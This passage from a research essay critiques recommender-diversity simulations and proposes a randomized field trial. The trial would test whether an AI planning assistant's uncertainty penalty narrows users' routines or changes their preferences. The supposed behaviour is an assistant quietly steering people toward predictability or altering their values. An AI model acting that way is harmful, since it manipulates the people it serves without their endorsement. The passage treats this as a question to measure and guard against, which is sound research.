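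In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi and colleagues extended this work to eight recommendation algorithms and two datasets, one of Amazon purchases and one of music listening. A simulated user follows a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a mix of popular, familiar and unknown items. The recommender retrains on these choices every month for two simulated years.

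At the end of the two years, users who followed more recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly, especially in music. But on Amazon, total purchases across users usually became more concentrated. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all purchases. With one algorithm, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. Three of the algorithms more than doubled the overlap between what different Amazon users bought. The changes in music listening were much smaller.

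At every adoption rate, however, individual consumption became less even each month, and the researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. That conclusion seems too strong, because consumption also became less even at an adoption rate of zero, where simulated users never followed a recommendation. The decline may come mostly from how the simulation models people's own choices, which favour items that they and others have already chosen. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing adoption rates at the same date, and that comparison suggests that the recommender increases individual diversity.

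Another problem with the individual measure is that it covers only the items a person has consumed. Someone who plays a single artist all year gets a Gini coefficient of 0, as does someone who divides her time equally among 50 artists, although their entropies are 0 and 5.6 bits respectively. A fall in this coefficient can therefore mean that someone has spread her attention more evenly over the same few things. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge this for one algorithm's effect on music listening.

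### A field trial that separates the causes

A trial with real people could separate any effect of the objective from the other causes of narrowing. The following proposed design uses the assistant that plans Ines's days.

For the first two months, nobody has the assistant, and the researchers record how participants spend their free evenings. They then randomly assign participants to four groups for six months. One group has no assistant. The other three have versions with the same language model, interface and planning horizon that differ only in their penalty. One version has no penalty, one has a penalty on epistemic uncertainty, and one has a penalty on total uncertainty. The two penalties should subtract the same amount from the average reward at the start, or one version may simply be more cautious than the other. Finally, the researchers withdraw the assistant from everyone for two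 months and keep recording.

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Assistant without a penalty, against no assistant | The effect of having an assistant at all, including common suggestions and people's efforts to be understood |
| Epistemic penalty, against no penalty | The effect of caution about missing data |
| Total-uncertainty penalty, against epistemic penalty | The effect of also penalising people's own variability |
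| Each version after withdrawal, against no assistant in the same weeks | How much of the change lasts without the assistant |
| Approval of changes with the assistant, against approval without it | Whether people endorse what the assistant changed more than they endorse ordinary change |

Common suggestions and the wish to be understood are present in all three versions, so their effects largely cancel when the researchers compare one penalty with another. If within-person entropy falls further under the total-uncertainty penalty than under the epistemic one, the penalty caused the difference. That result would supply the evidence missing from the fourth part of Russell's claim.

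A narrower range of activities would still not establish that the assistant changed anyone's preferences, because it might only have offered people fewer options. The researchers should therefore record what the assistant suggested as well as what people did. They could also offer everyone the same dozen activities each week after the assistant is withdrawn. If one group still chooses from a narrower range, its members' habits, knowledge or tastes have probably changed. If the groups choose alike, the assistant had mainly been limiting what people considered.

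Each version must learn only from its own group. On the video platform, treated and untreated users shared a recommender, so some of what it learned from one group may have reached the other. Luo and colleagues expect this made their estimates too small. Friends can also carry an effect between groups, because Ines can't go climbing with a friend whose assistant has booked him a dinner. Assigning whole groups of friends to the same version reduces this problem.

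With participants' consent, a copy of the forecasting model can also predict the evenings of the group that has no assistant, with the forecasts hidden from everyone. Its predictions will improve as it collects data. If predictions improve just as much for people who have the assistant, the model's learning is enough to explain the improvement. If they improve more for those people, and those people's entropy has also fallen, the people have become easier to predict.

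### Asking people whether they endorse the change

People may welcome lower entropy in their behavior. Ines may have wanted a regular bedtime for years, and her continued use of the assistant doesn't show whether she is glad of the change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms that infer what users want from what they do. Nobody asked the participants in the sleep experiment whether they were better off, so it leaves the same question open.

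At the start of the trial, the researchers can ask participants which changes they would welcome. After the withdrawal period, they can show each participant summaries of two typical months, one from before she had the assistant and one from when she had it. Without saying which is which, they can ask which month she would rather repeat. The group without an assistant should answer the same questions about the same months, because people may approve of whatever they have become used to.

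An assistant that changes what Ines values may also change whether she later approves, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy material, and random assignment can't prevent this. If she said at the start of the trial that she wanted more regular evenings and later approves of having them, the case for the change is fairly strong. If she said at the start that she wanted variety and now prefers routine, the researchers should report both answers without giving the later one priority.

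### What cost and ethics rule out

The trial needs many people because the differences may be small. If changes in within-person entropy have a standard deviation of 0.25 bits across participants, the researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 bits between them. Detecting a difference of 0.02 bits requires about 2,450 people in each. If the researchers assign people in clusters of five friends, and friends' changes have a correlation of 0.1, both numbers rise by 40%.

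Every participant also needs a similar number of recorded evenings because small samples make entropy look too low, as in the simulated test. Small samples also make people look more different from one another than they are, by about a quarter of a bit with 20 evenings and eight equally likely activities.

Researchers can't ethically test a version of the assistant on people if they expect it to do serious harm, so they have to start with a weak penalty, keep the assistant away from decisions such as medication, and stop if someone's life narrows sharply. A trial within these limits can detect mild effects but can't measure how much harm a strong penalty would do. When researchers withdraw the assistant, they may also need to replace its help with appointments for anyone who has come to depend on it.

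Researchers must also tell participants that the assistant might influence their routines. Some will then resist it or deliberately vary their evenings. Giving all four groups the same warning keeps the comparison fair, but the results will apply to people who have been warned, unlike most users of a commercial product.

The group without an assistant is the hardest to maintain. Few people would agree to avoid every AI system for ten months, so members of this group would go without the assistant being studied and perhaps use another. Outside researchers also can't change the penalty in a company's product, and the company that can has an interest in the result. If there is money for only two groups, comparing the total-uncertainty penalty with the epistemic one tests whether the objective matters, but not whether both versions narrow people's lives compared with having no assistant.
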